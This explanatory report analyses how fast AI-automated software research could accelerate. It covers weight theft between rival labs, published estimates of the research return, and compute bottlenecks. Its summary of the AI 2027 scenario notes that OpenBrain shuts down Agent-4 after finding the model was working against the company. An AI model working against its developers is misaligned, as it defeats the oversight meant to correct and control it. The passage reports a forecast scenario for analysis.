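Each new theft puts the thief level with the leader again. If the thief has half the compute, and the return and λ are both 1, stealing every two units of time keeps the leader's software at most twice as efficient as the thief's. At a return of 1.2, the thief has to steal more and more often to keep the gap within the same limit, because the leader's software takes less and less time to double in efficiency. By the time software has improved a thousandfold, the thief would have to steal about three times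 as often as at the start. At a return of 0.8, the thief could by then steal less than a fifth as often as at the start. The claim that competitors can always steal again therefore assumes much more if the return is high.

In *AI 2027*, Chinese leaders hesitate over whether to steal Agent-1 or wait for a better model, because they may succeed only once. In the equation, a single theft leaves the thief closer to the leader if it happens later, because the stolen model has had longer to improve on the leader's larger compute. Protecting the weights therefore matters more as the leader advances, although a thief that waits risks facing better security.

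A leader can also slow down on purpose, for instance by moving chips from improving its models to making them safe. This raises κ. Whatever the return, the leader stays level with the thief as long as it uses at least as much compute as the thief to improve software. On the national figures, the United States could move about 86% of its compute to safety before losing its edge. An American project with 20% of the world's compute, facing a pooled Chinese project with 10%, could move only half of its compute.

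In the "slowdown" ending of *AI 2027*, OpenBrain shuts down its best model, Agent-4, after finding that the model was working against the company. The safer replacement speeds up research 20-fold instead of 70-fold, and OpenBrain's Chinese rival, DeepCent, catches up. The American government then transfers the other leading companies' chips to OpenBrain, which raises its share of the world's compute from 20% to 50%, five times DeepCent's. By February 2028 OpenBrain is slowly pulling ahead again, with a 200-fold research speed-up against DeepCent's 150-fold, though cyberattacks are also slowing DeepCent by 40%.

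The leader can recover in this way because the thief has only just caught up. If the thief gets far ahead while the leader is slowing down, more chips may not be enough for the leader to catch up. At a return of 1.2, a leader with twice the thief's compute can still overtake a thief whose software is ten times as efficient as the leader's, but not one whose software is more than 64 times as efficient. At a return below one, a leader with more chips always catches up eventually, however long it has paused.

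## What values of the return have researchers estimated?

Researchers' central estimates of the return to software research run from about 0.8 to 4. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026), a paper from the research organisation GovAI, gives the latest estimate, 1.07, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 2.52. Researchers calculate these values by comparing how fast software improved in the past with how fast the work on it grew. Nobody has observed the return under the conditions in which a thief would use a stolen model, because nobody has yet run a fully automated research programme on a fixed stock of chips.

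Values in that interval imply very different outcomes. If a thief has half the leader's compute, the leader's long-run lead is about 1.8-fold at a return of 0.45 but grows without limit at 1.07.

### Dividing one growth rate by another

When software efficiency and research input both grow at steady rates, the return is the first rate divided by the second. Image recognition is a typical case. In the data that Erdil and colleagues use, the computing power needed to train a system to a fixed standard halved every nine months from 2012 to 2022, while the number of authors publishing in the field doubled about every 13 months. Each doubling of authors therefore came with about 1.45 doublings of software efficiency.

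Researchers usually give these growth rates in log points. A rate of 0.69 log points a year means one doubling a year, and a rate of 1 means a 2.7-fold rise a year.

The division is accurate only if both growth rates have been steady for some time. A team of constant size still improves its software, but its research input doesn't grow, so dividing by zero gives an infinite return whatever the true value. The division also overestimates the return for a young project, though by less, because much of the project's progress comes from having people work on it at all and little from adding more. Soon after a hiring boom, the estimate is too low, because research input jumps while the growth of software, under the law of motion, rises only gradually to its new steady rate.

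The error can be large. Between 2013 and 2024, the software efficiency of Stockfish, a leading open-source chess program, grew by 55% a year and its research input by 23% a year. Dividing the first rate by the second gives a return of 2.4, but Erdil and colleagues estimated 0.83 when they fitted the whole law of motion to the same data.

### Chess and the whole economy

The data on Stockfish are unusually good because its developers estimate how many rating points each new version gains. They also know that doubling the program's computing time adds about 100 points. Erdil and colleagues used this relation to convert ratings into software efficiency, which gave them 255 measurements. They measured research input by the number of tests that the project's shared testing system completed each day. The law of motion has three unknown constants, so fitting it takes at least four measurements of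 efficiency. In most fields, researchers have only an average rate of improvement between two dates.

The 0.83 estimate has a standard error of 0.15, so its 95% interval is about 0.53 to 1.12. Epoch AI gave this estimate more weight than its others because the data were better, and took it as weak evidence against a foom. However, developers may run more tests when they expect progress, which would distort the apparent effect of testing, and Erdil and colleagues found no good way to correct for this. They also think the link between tests and progress, though statistically significant, might not hold under a different model.

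For the American economy as a whole, the return is much lower. In 2020, the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues estimated it at about 0.32, using data from 1948 to 2014. Dividing productivity growth (1.41% a year) by growth in the number of researchers (5.15% a year) gives 0.27, and Erdil and colleagues' fuller fit gives about 0.25. But productivity and the number of researchers rose so closely together that, for separating λ from β, the 67 years of data are equivalent to only about three independent observations. A statistical test could not rule out that the number of researchers had no effect on productivity. For software, the figure is mainly useful as a reminder that most research has lower returns than the fields where progress has been fastest.

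### Fields with a single growth rate

For most software, researchers know only the average rate of progress over a period of years. For four such fields, Erdil and colleagues started with a range of possible returns centred on one, with 90% of the probability between 0.03 and 37.5. They then narrowed the range using each field's average growth rate. They measured research input by counting the people who had published on the subject.

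All four medians were above one, at 1.08 for linear programming (finding the best plan under fixed constraints, such as the cheapest delivery schedule), 1.44 for computer vision, 1.58 for reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and 3.54 for SAT solvers, which work out whether a logical formula can be true. Only the 90% interval for SAT solvers lies entirely above one, and that estimate rests on little evidence. Erdil and colleagues derived its two-year doubling time by combining the classic two-year doubling time for hardware with a remark in another paper's abstract that algorithms had contributed at least as much as hardware.

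One growth rate per field is too little data to check whether the law of motion fits. The separate exponents also look wrong, since the median λ exceeds its usual limit of one in all four fields. Ho and Whitfill call this unrealistic in their November 2025 Epoch AI article, *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, but they hope the ratio of the exponents is still about right.

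Ho and Whitfill repeated the estimate, measuring research input by the number of papers instead of authors. They estimate a return of 1.26 for computer vision, compared with the 1.44 that Erdil and colleagues got using authors. For language models they estimate 1.89, with a 90% interval from 1.07 to 3.21.

### Forethought's adjustments

The starting figures do not measure the return that a population of AI researchers would get with a fixed stock of chips, and Forethought has tried twice to correct for the difference. In March 2025, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson gave a best guess for Forethought of 1 to 4 for the return. They used computer vision and the other fields above, and also looked at algorithms of every kind, whose median efficiency rose by 28% a year over several decades. American programming jobs and computer science degrees grew by about 7% a year from 1970 to 2014. Dividing the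 first growth rate by the second gives a return of about 4. Eth and Davidson advise particular caution with this figure because close to half of the algorithm families barely improved, so a few more stagnant families would have put the median, and with it the return, near zero.

They allowed up to a doubling for improvements made after a model's main training, and roughly another doubling for gains in capability. They then lowered the whole range to 0.5–2 to account for a fixed stock of chips.

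In August 2025, Davidson and Thomas Houlden, also for Forethought, settled on 1.2 and set out each step.

| Step | Change | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Training efficiency in computer vision | – | 1.4 |
| Efficiency gains also make models more capable | × 2 | 2.8 |
| Improvements after the main training | × 1.45 | 4 |
| Experiment compute stops growing | × 0.75 | 3 |
| No new scale of hardware to exploit | × 9/16 | 1.7 |
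| Returns worsen before full automation | − 0.5 | 1.2 |

*How Davidson and Houlden reach their median. The third and fourth changes are rounded.*

Davidson and Houlden apply the doubling because a developer whose training becomes twice as efficient can train a model with twice the effective computing power, and that model is better as well as cheaper. Small machine-learning experiments suggest the gain is worth about 1.7 doublings in the number of AI researchers, and studies of human productivity suggest 2.5. Davidson and Houlden chose 2. The factor of 1.45 covers better prompts, further training for particular tasks, and tools built around a model. It is a rough judgement, because these improvements may soon run out if the underlying model stays the same.

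Growing computing power has helped software research in two ways that a fixed stock of chips would not. First, it has let researchers run more experiments, and Davidson and Houlden reduce their estimate of the return by a quarter to account for this. Second, it has let researchers look for algorithms that work only at scales nobody had tried before, where easy discoveries remained. OpenAI found that efficiency in image recognition doubled every 16 months when measured at a fixed level of performance, which leaves out most of these discoveries. Epoch AI's figure for image recognition was 9 months. Davidson and Houlden multiply their estimate by 9/16 to convert from Epoch AI's rate of progress to OpenAI's.

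The researchers make the last deduction because they expect software to become more like other fields as the easy gains run out. They guess that software is about ten tenfold improvements from its ceiling and that the return falls evenly to zero as it approaches that ceiling. Starting from 1.7, the return would fall by 0.17 with each tenfold improvement, and they expect about three of those by 2030.

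The upward adjustments multiply the starting figure by about 2.9, and the downward adjustments then cut the result by about 70%, so the final estimate is close to the starting figure. Leaving out the doubling for capability would lower the estimate from 1.2 to 0.6, which is below one, and leaving out the correction for the scale of hardware would raise it to 2.1. (Both figures are recalculations, which Davidson and Houlden do not report.) They chose their range of 0.4 to 3.6 by judgement, allowing a factor of three on either side of 1.2. They spread the probability evenly across this range on a logarithmic scale, which puts about 60% of it above one.

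### Estimates from the leading laboratories

The companies that build the best models differ from the research fields that Erdil and colleagues studied, so Ho and Whitfill also made an estimate from OpenAI's inputs since the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. OpenAI's staff grew by 0.85 log points a year and its spending on compute by 1.3. Ho and Whitfill gave compute a weight of two-thirds, their estimate of its share of research spending, so total research input grew by about 1.15 log points a year. They used 1.1 log points a year for the growth of training efficiency. Dividing this by the growth of research input gives a return of about 0.96, before any deduction to account for experiment compute no longer growing. Dividing by staff growth alone gives about 1.3.

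Tadepalli uses staff numbers to estimate the return. He combines OpenAI's headcount with a figure of about 140% annual growth for AI laboratories as a whole, and puts the growth of research input at 0.86 log points a year, or about 2.4-fold. He averages four series to put the growth of software efficiency at 0.92 log points a year, or about 2.5-fold. Dividing 0.92 by 0.86 gives a return of 1.07. To find the margin of error, he drew 200,000 sets of input values at random from their plausible ranges, and the return was above one in 56% of them.

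| Source | Software and years | Research input | Return | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bloom and colleagues | US economy, 1948–2014 | researchers | 0.32 | – |
| Erdil and colleagues | chess, 2013–2024 | tests run | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 (95%) |
| Erdil and colleagues | linear programming, 1998–2018 | authors | 1.08 | 0.25–3.10 (90%) |
| Erdil and colleagues | computer vision, 2012–2022 | authors | 1.44 | 0.82–2.42 (90%) |
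| Erdil and colleagues | reinforcement learning, 2015–2019 | authors | 1.58 | 0.46–3.67 (90%) |
| Erdil and colleagues | SAT solvers, 1997–2018 | authors | 3.54 | 1.28–6.90 (90%) |
| Forethought, March 2025 | several fields | mainly researchers | – | 1–4 (judgement) |
| Forethought, August 2025 | computer vision, adjusted | authors | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 (judgement) |
| Ho and Whitfill | computer vision | papers | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 (90%) |
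| Ho and Whitfill | language models | papers | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 (90%) |
| Ho and Whitfill | language models, 2022–2025 | OpenAI's staff and compute | 0.96 | – |
| Tadepalli | average of four series | laboratory staff | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 (95%) |

*Published estimates of the return. The 0.96 follows from Ho and Whitfill's inputs.*

### The choice of output series

Tadepalli's four series measure different kinds of progress, and the return depends heavily on which one goes into the division.

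| What the series measures | Growth, log points a year | Return |
|---|---|---|
| Computing needed to run a language model at a fixed score | 1.17 | 1.36 |
| Computing needed to train a language model to a fixed standard | 0.99 | 1.15 |
| Computing needed to train an image-recognition system to a fixed standard | 0.92 | 1.07 |
| Training improvements that help equally at any scale | 0.09 | 0.10 |

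*Calculated by dividing each of Tadepalli's series by his 0.86 for research input.*

The 1.17 comes from prices that Hans Gundlach and colleagues tracked for models whose weights anyone can download. They measured what customers paid for a fixed score on a test of graduate-level science questions. After they removed the effect of cheaper hardware, the cost still fell 3.22-fold a year, with a 90% interval from 1.54 to 6.75. Tadepalli gives this series half the weight because it is the only one that measures the cost of running a model. The series covers few models and runs only from April 2024 to November 2025.

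The estimates of 0.99 and 0.92 are based on how quickly the computing needed to train a model to a fixed level of performance has fallen. For language models, it halved every 8.4 months by one estimate (95% interval 4.5 to 14.3 months), across 231 models from 2012 to 2023. For image recognition, the estimated halving time is 9 months (interval 4 to 25 months).

The figure of 0.09 log points a year comes from Gundlach and colleagues, who retrained old model designs with and without particular innovations and extrapolated the results to the computing power of leading models. They accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023, of which 2,700-fold came from changes whose benefit depends on scale. The remaining gain is about 2.6-fold over eleven years, or 0.09 log points a year, which gives a return of about 0.1. Including the scale-dependent changes raises the gain to 0.80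 log points a year and the return to 0.93. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* reports a similar contrast. Three improvements that work at any scale together gave a gain of about 3.5-fold in a small experiment, while scale-dependent ones can give 10- to 50-fold or more. The difference is particularly important for a thief with few chips, who may benefit less from scale-dependent improvements.

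The estimate also depends on the weights given to the four series. Recalculating from Tadepalli's figures gives a return of 0.92 if all four count equally, and 1.26 if the lowest is left out and the others keep their relative weights.

Estimates based on raw prices would be far higher. Epoch AI reported in September 2026 that the price of AI was falling 13-fold a year, which would imply a return of about 3 if software improvements caused the entire decline. But prices also reflect hardware and profit margins, and developers can spend more on training to get a model that is cheaper to run, which shifts costs from running the model to training it without improving the software.

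### What counts as research input

Each of these estimates needs a measure of the work behind the progress, but ideas also come from outside whatever group the researcher counts. Ho and Whitfill give the example of residual connections, which pass information around a layer of a neural network. They are common in language models but were inspired largely by computer vision. Counting only language papers would leave out that vision work, just as counting only OpenAI's staff would leave out the academics whose ideas OpenAI uses.

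Academic research has probably grown more slowly than the companies, so including it would lower the growth of research input and raise the return. Tadepalli reports that research and engineering staff across the sector grow by about 23% a year, or 0.21 log points. Dividing his 0.92 for software by 0.21 would give a return of about 4.4. Using Ho and Whitfill's mixture of staff and compute instead would give 0.80. Ho and Whitfill concede that there is a case for the narrower counts, because ideas from outside the large companies may not work at the scale of leading models.

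A headcount also counts every employee equally. If a company doubles its staff by hiring people less productive than those it already has, its effective research input less than doubles, and the true return is higher than the estimate. The growing use of AI in research biases the estimate in the opposite direction. Tadepalli treats AI's share of the work as small over the years he measures, which is reasonable for 2023. But by August 2026 Claude led about a quarter of Anthropic's research and development work, so a headcount for 2026 would leave out much of the input and overstate the return.

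Tadepalli also measures staff growth largely since late 2022, when hiring took off, while three of his four efficiency series go back to 2012. Dividing average software progress over a long period by staff growth during a short burst of hiring probably gives too low a return.

### Running costs, training costs and capability

The feedback loop depends on how many AI researchers a fixed stock of chips can run, so the relevant measure is how efficiently a model runs, but most of the data concern training. The computer-vision series measures the computing needed for training, and the reinforcement-learning series measures how much experience a system needs to perform well.

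Training and running efficiency have sometimes improved at similar rates. OpenAI found that the compute needed to train an image-recognition system to a fixed level of performance halved every 16 months from 2012 to 2019, and the compute needed to run one halved every 15 months from 2012 to 2017. Tadepalli's figures for language models are also close, at 0.99 for training and 1.17 for running, though they cover different years. Training efficiency is therefore a tolerable proxy for running efficiency, but nobody has shown that the two must improve at similar rates once AI does the research.

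Training efficiency can also contribute to the feedback loop through better models, whose value is hard to express as a number of copies. Eth and Davidson count a capability gain as one doubling of software if it raises AI's research output as much as doubling the number of copies would. The definition is clear but difficult to apply. For example, OpenAI made ChatGPT by adapting an existing model to hold a useful conversation, and no benchmark measures how many extra copies that change was worth.

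Eth and Davidson think that estimates that leave out capability understate the return, perhaps by half. Ho and Whitfill are less sure that including it would raise the return. Doubling AIs' intelligence might be worth far more than doubling their number, which would raise the return. But intelligence has plausibly grown much more slowly than computing efficiency, so a return calculated from it could be lower. Tadepalli counts better work on tasks AI can already do as a gain in efficiency, and treats the ability to do new tasks as a separate condition for accelerating progress.

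### Margins of error and doubts about the measure

The intervals in the table show how uncertain each estimate is if its data measure the right thing. Tadepalli's interval runs from 0.45 to 2.52, but his own lowest efficiency series gives 0.10. The interval excludes that value because he averages the sources' separate margins of error, which leaves out how much the sources differ from each other. His interval fairly reflects the noise in the series and the uncertainty about staff growth, but it largely omits the uncertainty about which series to use.

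Ho and Whitfill's estimates also depend on which input they use. Their 90% interval for language models lies just above one when based on papers, while their inputs from OpenAI give 0.96. More papers and more years of the same data would narrow the interval but would not show which kind of input is correct.

Historical estimates of the return may also not apply to automated research. Jones designed his model for economies in which the number of researchers and their productivity grow by a few percent a year. An automated laboratory might multiply its research input by thousands within a few years, and no data show whether the model's exponents would stay the same.

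Ho and Whitfill recommend running experiments rather than doing more statistical analysis of existing data. They suggest testing whether algorithms found in small training runs still work in large ones, and how much of the measured progress comes from better training data. These experiments would reduce uncertainty about what the estimates mean, but the most informative ones may need as much computing power as training a leading model, which few organisations have.

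### Which estimates are still current

The data behind the estimate for the American economy end in 2014, before modern AI, and those for linear programming, SAT solvers and reinforcement learning end in 2018 or 2019. These estimates are useful for comparing software with other kinds of research, but they are weak evidence about language models. The chess data are better and run to 2024, though chess engines are much narrower programs than language models. Davidson and Houlden's estimate of 1.2 has replaced the March 2025 range of 1 to 4, which people still cite. It depends on computer-vision data that end in 2022.

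Tadepalli's 1.07 is the current estimate, but it uses no efficiency data from after November 2025, so it doesn't reflect the changes in the laboratories during 2026.

A return of 1.07 is so close to one that whether the true value is slightly above or below one makes little difference at first. With λ at 1, each software doubling takes about 4% less time than the last at a return of 1.07, and about 5% more at 0.93. Suppose again that a stolen model gives an automated programme software four times as efficient as that of an unaided programme with the same chips. After five units of time, each as long as the unaided programme's first doubling, the lead is about 6-fold at a return of 1.07 and 3-fold at 0.93. After ten units, it is about 13-fold and 2.5-fold. The results differ much more between the ends of Tadepalli's interval. At 0.45, the fourfold lead shrinks to 1.5-fold in five units, while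 at 2.52, the equation gives the thief's software infinite efficiency before the end of the second unit. These figures are calculated from the law of motion, not taken from his paper.

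## Does a shortage of computing for experiments push the return below one?

Tadepalli's estimate of 1.07 does not correct for the computing power that experiments need, which he leaves to future work. That estimate and nearly all the others use data from years when AI companies added chips at least as fast as staff, whereas the software-only loop runs on a fixed number of chips.

The simplest model overstates the feedback loop because it counts AI researchers as the only research input. Better software multiplies the researchers, but it may not multiply the experiments they can run. A restaurant that hires a hundred cooks to invent dishes will not get a hundred times as many new dishes if it still has one oven. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments and only 10% to final training runs.

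### Two inputs instead of one

Whitfill and Wu replace the single research input with a function F of two inputs:

dA/dt = θ A^φ F(K, L)^λ

F(K, L) = [γ K^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ) L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

K is experiment compute and L is the total number of human and AI researchers. The share γ, between zero and one, sets how much compute counts relative to labour. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace the other. At σ = 0 neither can replace the other, just as extra taxi drivers cannot carry more passengers without extra taxis. At σ = 1 the function simplifies to K^γ L^(1−γ). The exponent φ equals 1 − β in the notation used so far.

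Once AI can do everything a human researcher does, L grows in proportion to software efficiency, while K stays fixed. A 1% rise in L then raises research effort by less than 1%, and that smaller percentage is called labour's weight. The equations imply that progress speeds up only while the return multiplied by labour's weight is above one. Whitfill and Wu's three conditions for explosive growth follow from how labour's weight changes as the number of AI researchers grows.

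If σ is above one, the condition is φ + λ > 1. Researchers can then make up for missing experiments, for example by thinking harder about which ideas to test, and labour's weight approaches one as the number of researchers grows. The condition is equivalent to a return above one, so the simplest model is right in the long run.

If σ equals one, the condition is φ + (1−γ)λ > 1. Adding researchers always helps, but labour's weight stays fixed at 1 − γ, so the return has to exceed 1/(1−γ). That threshold is 2 if compute and labour have equal weight and 3 if compute has two-thirds of the weight.

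If σ is below one, the inputs are complements, so the scarcer one limits progress. Labour's weight shrinks towards zero, and research effort approaches a ceiling that depends on the chips. Progress could then keep accelerating only if φ > 1, which requires improvements to become easier to find. Whitfill and Wu consider this fairly implausible. Progress could still speed up temporarily before research effort nears the ceiling.

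### What four laboratories bought

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from what OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek bought between 2014 and 2024, using 27 observations that each cover one company in one year. Computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages over that period. A company that can easily replace people with chips will respond by buying many more chips per employee, while the ratio will hardly change at a company that cannot.

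With raw compute as the input, the estimate is σ = 2.58, so chips and researchers replace each other easily. With compute measured in near-frontier experiments, meaning the number of training runs as large as the company's biggest that its research chips could carry out, the estimate is σ = −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would mean that researchers cannot replace such experiments at all.

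The two results differ because the price of raw compute fell while the price of a near-frontier experiment rose. The largest training runs grew so quickly that the price of an experiment of comparable size rose faster than wages. In both versions, companies devoted a growing share of their research budgets to compute. This suggests that compute can replace other inputs if the falling price is the right measure, but that companies can't do without it if the rising price is.

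The data are weak because Whitfill and Wu had a figure for research compute only for OpenAI in 2024, when the company reportedly spent a third as much on it as on training. They applied that ratio to every company in every year. If the ratio was wrong by the same factor throughout, the estimates would not change, but if the true ratio changed over time, both would be distorted. The assumption matters most for the near-frontier version, because it implies that the number of near-frontier experiments a company can run never changes. The estimate of −0.10 therefore depends entirely on how headcount moved with prices at a given size of training run, which makes it hard to tell how well people can replace experiments.

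The other inputs are also rough. The headcounts include sales and operations staff. Reliable wage data exist for DeepMind up to 2023 and for OpenAI from 2016 to 2018, and Whitfill and Wu filled the gaps from job postings and salary websites. They also had to guess which chips each company was using.

They repeated the analysis in several ways and judged the results qualitatively similar each time. The near-frontier estimate stayed around zero or below, but the raw-compute estimate was less stable. It fell to 1.49, with a standard error of about 0.65, when they used only the years from 2020, and to 0.89 when they calculated compute prices differently. The second figure is below 1, the threshold that determines whether chips or researchers limit progress.

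The case for the near-frontier version rests on a test of the raw-compute version. If raw compute were the right input, adding the size of the largest training runs to the analysis should not have changed the estimate, but the estimate changed completely. Both versions could still be wrong. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call these findings inconclusive.

### How much faster could research go?

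If σ is below one, fixed compute puts a ceiling on how fast software can improve. Tom Davidson works through an example of how high that ceiling is in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). He uses the same kind of function with a substitution parameter, ρ = (σ−1)/σ, which is zero when σ is one and negative when σ is below one. He gives compute and labour equal weight today, keeps compute fixed, and calculates how much faster software would improve with unlimited AI researchers.

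Progress can never be more than 0.5^(1/ρ) times as fast as today. That limit is about 6 times at ρ = −0.4 and about 30 times at ρ = −0.2. The value of −0.4 comes from a 2014 estimate for American manufacturing, which researchers at Epoch AI had used to argue that a software-only acceleration would soon die out.

| Research labour, as a multiple of today's | ρ = −0.4 | ρ = −0.2 | ρ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
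| 2 | 1.38 | 1.40 | 1.41 |
| 10 | 2.4 | 2.8 | 3.2 |
| 1,000 | 4.9 | 10 | 32 |
| 100,000 | 5.5 | 20 | 316 |
| Unlimited | 5.7 | 32 | no limit |

*Pace of software progress as a multiple of today's, with fixed compute. Calculated from Davidson's formula.*

These figures describe the pace before ideas get harder to find. Once research effort is close to its ceiling, more AI researchers add almost nothing, and software progress slows just as it would with a human staff of constant size.

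Davidson was told that economists' estimates of ρ range from −1.2 to −0.15, which would limit progress to between 2 and 100 times today's pace. He doubts that these estimates apply to AI research because they generally come from cases where the ratio of labour to capital varied about twofold, whereas automated research could multiply labour by many thousands. The top row of the table supports his doubt. At twice today's labour, the three values of ρ give nearly the same result, so it would be very difficult to distinguish a ceiling of 6 from no ceiling using data from that range.

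He also notes that estimates over longer periods tend to find weaker limits, perhaps because producers eventually reorganise around whatever is plentiful. AI researchers might reorganise a laboratory in days or weeks. His informed guess, after talking to AI researchers about what they would do with abundant labour, is that a limit below 10 is implausible and that ρ is most likely between −0.2 and 0.

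Even ρ = −0.2 is a serious obstacle to continued acceleration. At a thousand times today's research labour, labour's weight falls from 0.5 to 0.2, so the return would have to be above 5 for progress to keep speeding up. At ρ = −0.1 it would have to be above 3. (Both thresholds are calculated from the formula.) Research could still run at ten times today's pace for a while, but the feedback loop would no longer sustain itself. Davidson's optimism about the loop therefore depends heavily on his other argument, that better software also reduces the computing that experiments need.

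### A correction that divides the return by three

Ho and Whitfill take the middle case, σ = 1, in which a shortage of experiments slows research without stopping it. The return to adding AI researchers alone is then the ordinary return multiplied by 1 − ε, where ε is compute's weight in research.

For ε they again use compute's share of research spending, since a company that spends its money well will spend more on the input that contributes more. OpenAI's 2024 budget had $700 million for salaries and $1 billion for research compute, so compute was 59% of the total. The share rises to about 75% when the calculation counts only research staff and includes employees' shares and a wider set of research costs. They use two-thirds, which lies between these figures and means dividing every estimate of the return by three.

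Their estimate for language models falls from 1.89 to 0.63, and the one for computer vision from 1.26 to 0.42. The top of the 90% interval for language models falls from 3.21 to 1.07. Applying the same correction to Tadepalli's estimate of 1.07 gives about 0.36.

The correction can also make the advantage from a stolen model fade instead of compound. In the earlier example, the thief has a fourfold lead over an unaided, fully automated programme with the same chips, and λ is 1. With a return of 1.89 and no correction, the thief's software reaches infinity in the equations in less than two units of time, where one unit is the time the unaided programme takes for its first doubling. With the correction, the calculated lead shrinks to about 2.3-fold after five units and 1.5-fold after twenty. The example does not show whether the limit slows a thief more if it has fewer chips than the leader.

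Forethought's estimate of 1.2 already includes a deduction of one-quarter for experiment compute. Using Ho and Whitfill's deduction of two-thirds instead, with the other steps unchanged, would give about 0.5.

The size of the correction is debatable. Cunningham and colleagues point out that spending shares match the true weights only if companies choose their inputs well, and otherwise reflect what the companies believe. Ho and Whitfill describe their two-thirds figure as a snapshot. It dates from when nearly all research compute went to experiments and training, and companies have since begun to spend heavily on running AI researchers, which counts as labour. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months, but the share started very low, so labour's weight may not have risen much yet.

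A correction much smaller than two-thirds can bring the return below one. If the uncorrected return is 1.07, a compute weight of 7% is enough, and if it is 1.89, the weight must be about 47%.

### Cheaper experiments

More efficient software can reduce the computing power needed for experiments as well as for running AI researchers. If training a model of a given ability takes half the computing power it used to, the same chips can test twice as many ideas on models of that ability. Forethought's first report on the subject argues that algorithmic improvements have historically made both experiments and training runs more efficient.

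If software gains applied equally to experiments and researchers, both inputs would grow in proportion to software efficiency, and so would research effort. The threshold would then go back to a return of one, whatever the value of σ.

This requires that experiments on models of a fixed ability remain useful, however good the best models become. The near-frontier version of Whitfill and Wu's model assumes the opposite. A software improvement that halves the computing an experiment needs also lets the company train a frontier model with twice the effective computing power. The experiment then has to grow by the same factor, so the number of useful experiments the company can run stays the same. Chan and colleagues consider this the central question. They write that the limited data suggest a software-only acceleration is impossible if experiments have to grow in proportion to frontier training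 runs, but that nobody knows whether they do.

Experiments may benefit from only part of each software gain. Suppose σ is one, compute's weight is two-thirds, and half of each gain (on a logarithmic scale) reaches experiments. The return is then multiplied by two-thirds instead of one-third, so a return of 1.89 becomes 1.26 and a return of 1.26 becomes 0.84. These figures are also calculated from the model, and nobody has measured what fraction of software gains reaches experiments.

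Davidson's strongest evidence comes from the past ten years, when the size of training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite growth of 4 to 5 times a year for training runs since 2010 and about 3.3 times a year for the stock of chips. At those rates, the number of near-frontier experiments the world could run fell by roughly a fifth to a third each year. Software still improved about threefold a year, on the usual estimate for language models. If researchers could not replace near-frontier experiments, progress should have slowed.

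This is good evidence against the most extreme version of the limit, but weaker evidence against milder ones, because the number of researchers was growing quickly at the same time and could have made up for the missing experiments. The leading companies may also have acquired a growing share of the world's chips, in which case their supply of experiments fell less than the world's.

### Better judgement

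A good researcher learns more from each experiment than a poor one, by choosing better ideas, designing cleaner tests and stopping a failing run early. Economists' estimates of substitution mostly concern adding workers, not making them better. Davidson reports a survey of eight AI researchers by the forecasters Eli Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo. Their median guess was that AI progress would be six times as fast if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one instead of its median one. Taken literally, that exceeds the ceiling of 5.7 at ρ = −0.4, with no extra chips and no superhuman ability. However, it is a guess by only eight people about a situation none of them has seen.

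Better judgement can remove the limit only if it keeps improving. In the formula, learning ten times as much from each experiment has the same effect as having ten times as many chips. The ceiling rises tenfold, say from 6 to 57 times today's pace, but remains. To remove it, judgement would have to improve with every doubling of software efficiency, well past the level of the best people, and there is presumably some limit to how much anyone can learn from a single experiment.

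Davidson also gives a thought experiment that he credits to the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt. Unlimited AI researchers could work out by hand what a neural network would do, so they would not need to run any experiments. This shows that labour can replace compute in principle, but AI researchers themselves run on chips, and a model doing the arithmetic in its own reasoning would use far more computing than running the experiment.

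### Small runs in place of large ones

The limit would also loosen if researchers could predict from a small training run what will work in a large one. They already do this to some extent with scaling laws, which are formulas fitted to small runs and used to predict how much better a larger model will be.

Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, added up the computing used for experiments in the original papers behind 36 innovations in Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, two leading open-weight models. About half of the innovations took no more computing than training GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model. A group with eight of Nvidia's H100 chips could also have developed about half of them. A quarter needed almost no computing because they were faster ways of doing the same arithmetic, although testing some of these required many chips at once.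 The team that invented the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, trained its models on a single machine with eight chips.

These figures count only successful, published experiments. They leave out failed attempts, later tests at larger scale and work that companies keep secret, and they give a minor improvement the same weight as the Transformer. Among the innovations that needed a significant amount of computing, the amount used was also growing by about 2.5 times a year. Barnett projects that by 2028 the median one would use about 10^24 operations and 1,000 H100 chips. That would still be 10 to 100 times less than a leading company used for a frontier model in 2025.

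In a guest article for Epoch AI, Henry Josephson was less hopeful, concluding that the largest advances needed a lot of computing to develop and validate. A reader pointed out in reply that the three largest advances the article discusses, including the Transformer, all first appeared at tiny scale, using around ten million times less computing than a current frontier run. The reader argued that it doesn't matter if an improvement helps little in a small model, as long as a careful researcher can tell from small models that it will help a lot in a large one.

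Barnett's list of successes cannot show how well small experiments predict what works at frontier scale, because many ideas look promising in small models and fail in large ones, and the list contains only the ones that survived. For small experiments to get around a shortage of computing, their useful size also has to keep shrinking relative to the frontier as software improves. If researchers can always learn from experiments a thousandth the size of a frontier run, they can run a thousand times as many, but Whitfill and Wu show that this fixed ratio leaves their conditions unchanged.

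A fixed stock of chips could also hold back progress after researchers discover a better algorithm. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which better algorithms improve a model only when there is enough training compute to exploit them. Researchers might then find excellent algorithms but have too few chips to use them. But Cunningham and colleagues also suggest that companies may have found algorithms that suit large scale because they expected more chips, and that a programme with a fixed stock would look for algorithms that make the most of small runs.

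### How to measure it

Cunningham and colleagues propose giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and experiment compute, which would be expensive. A cheaper version would vary the amount of AI labour instead of human labour. It would be cheaper still to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

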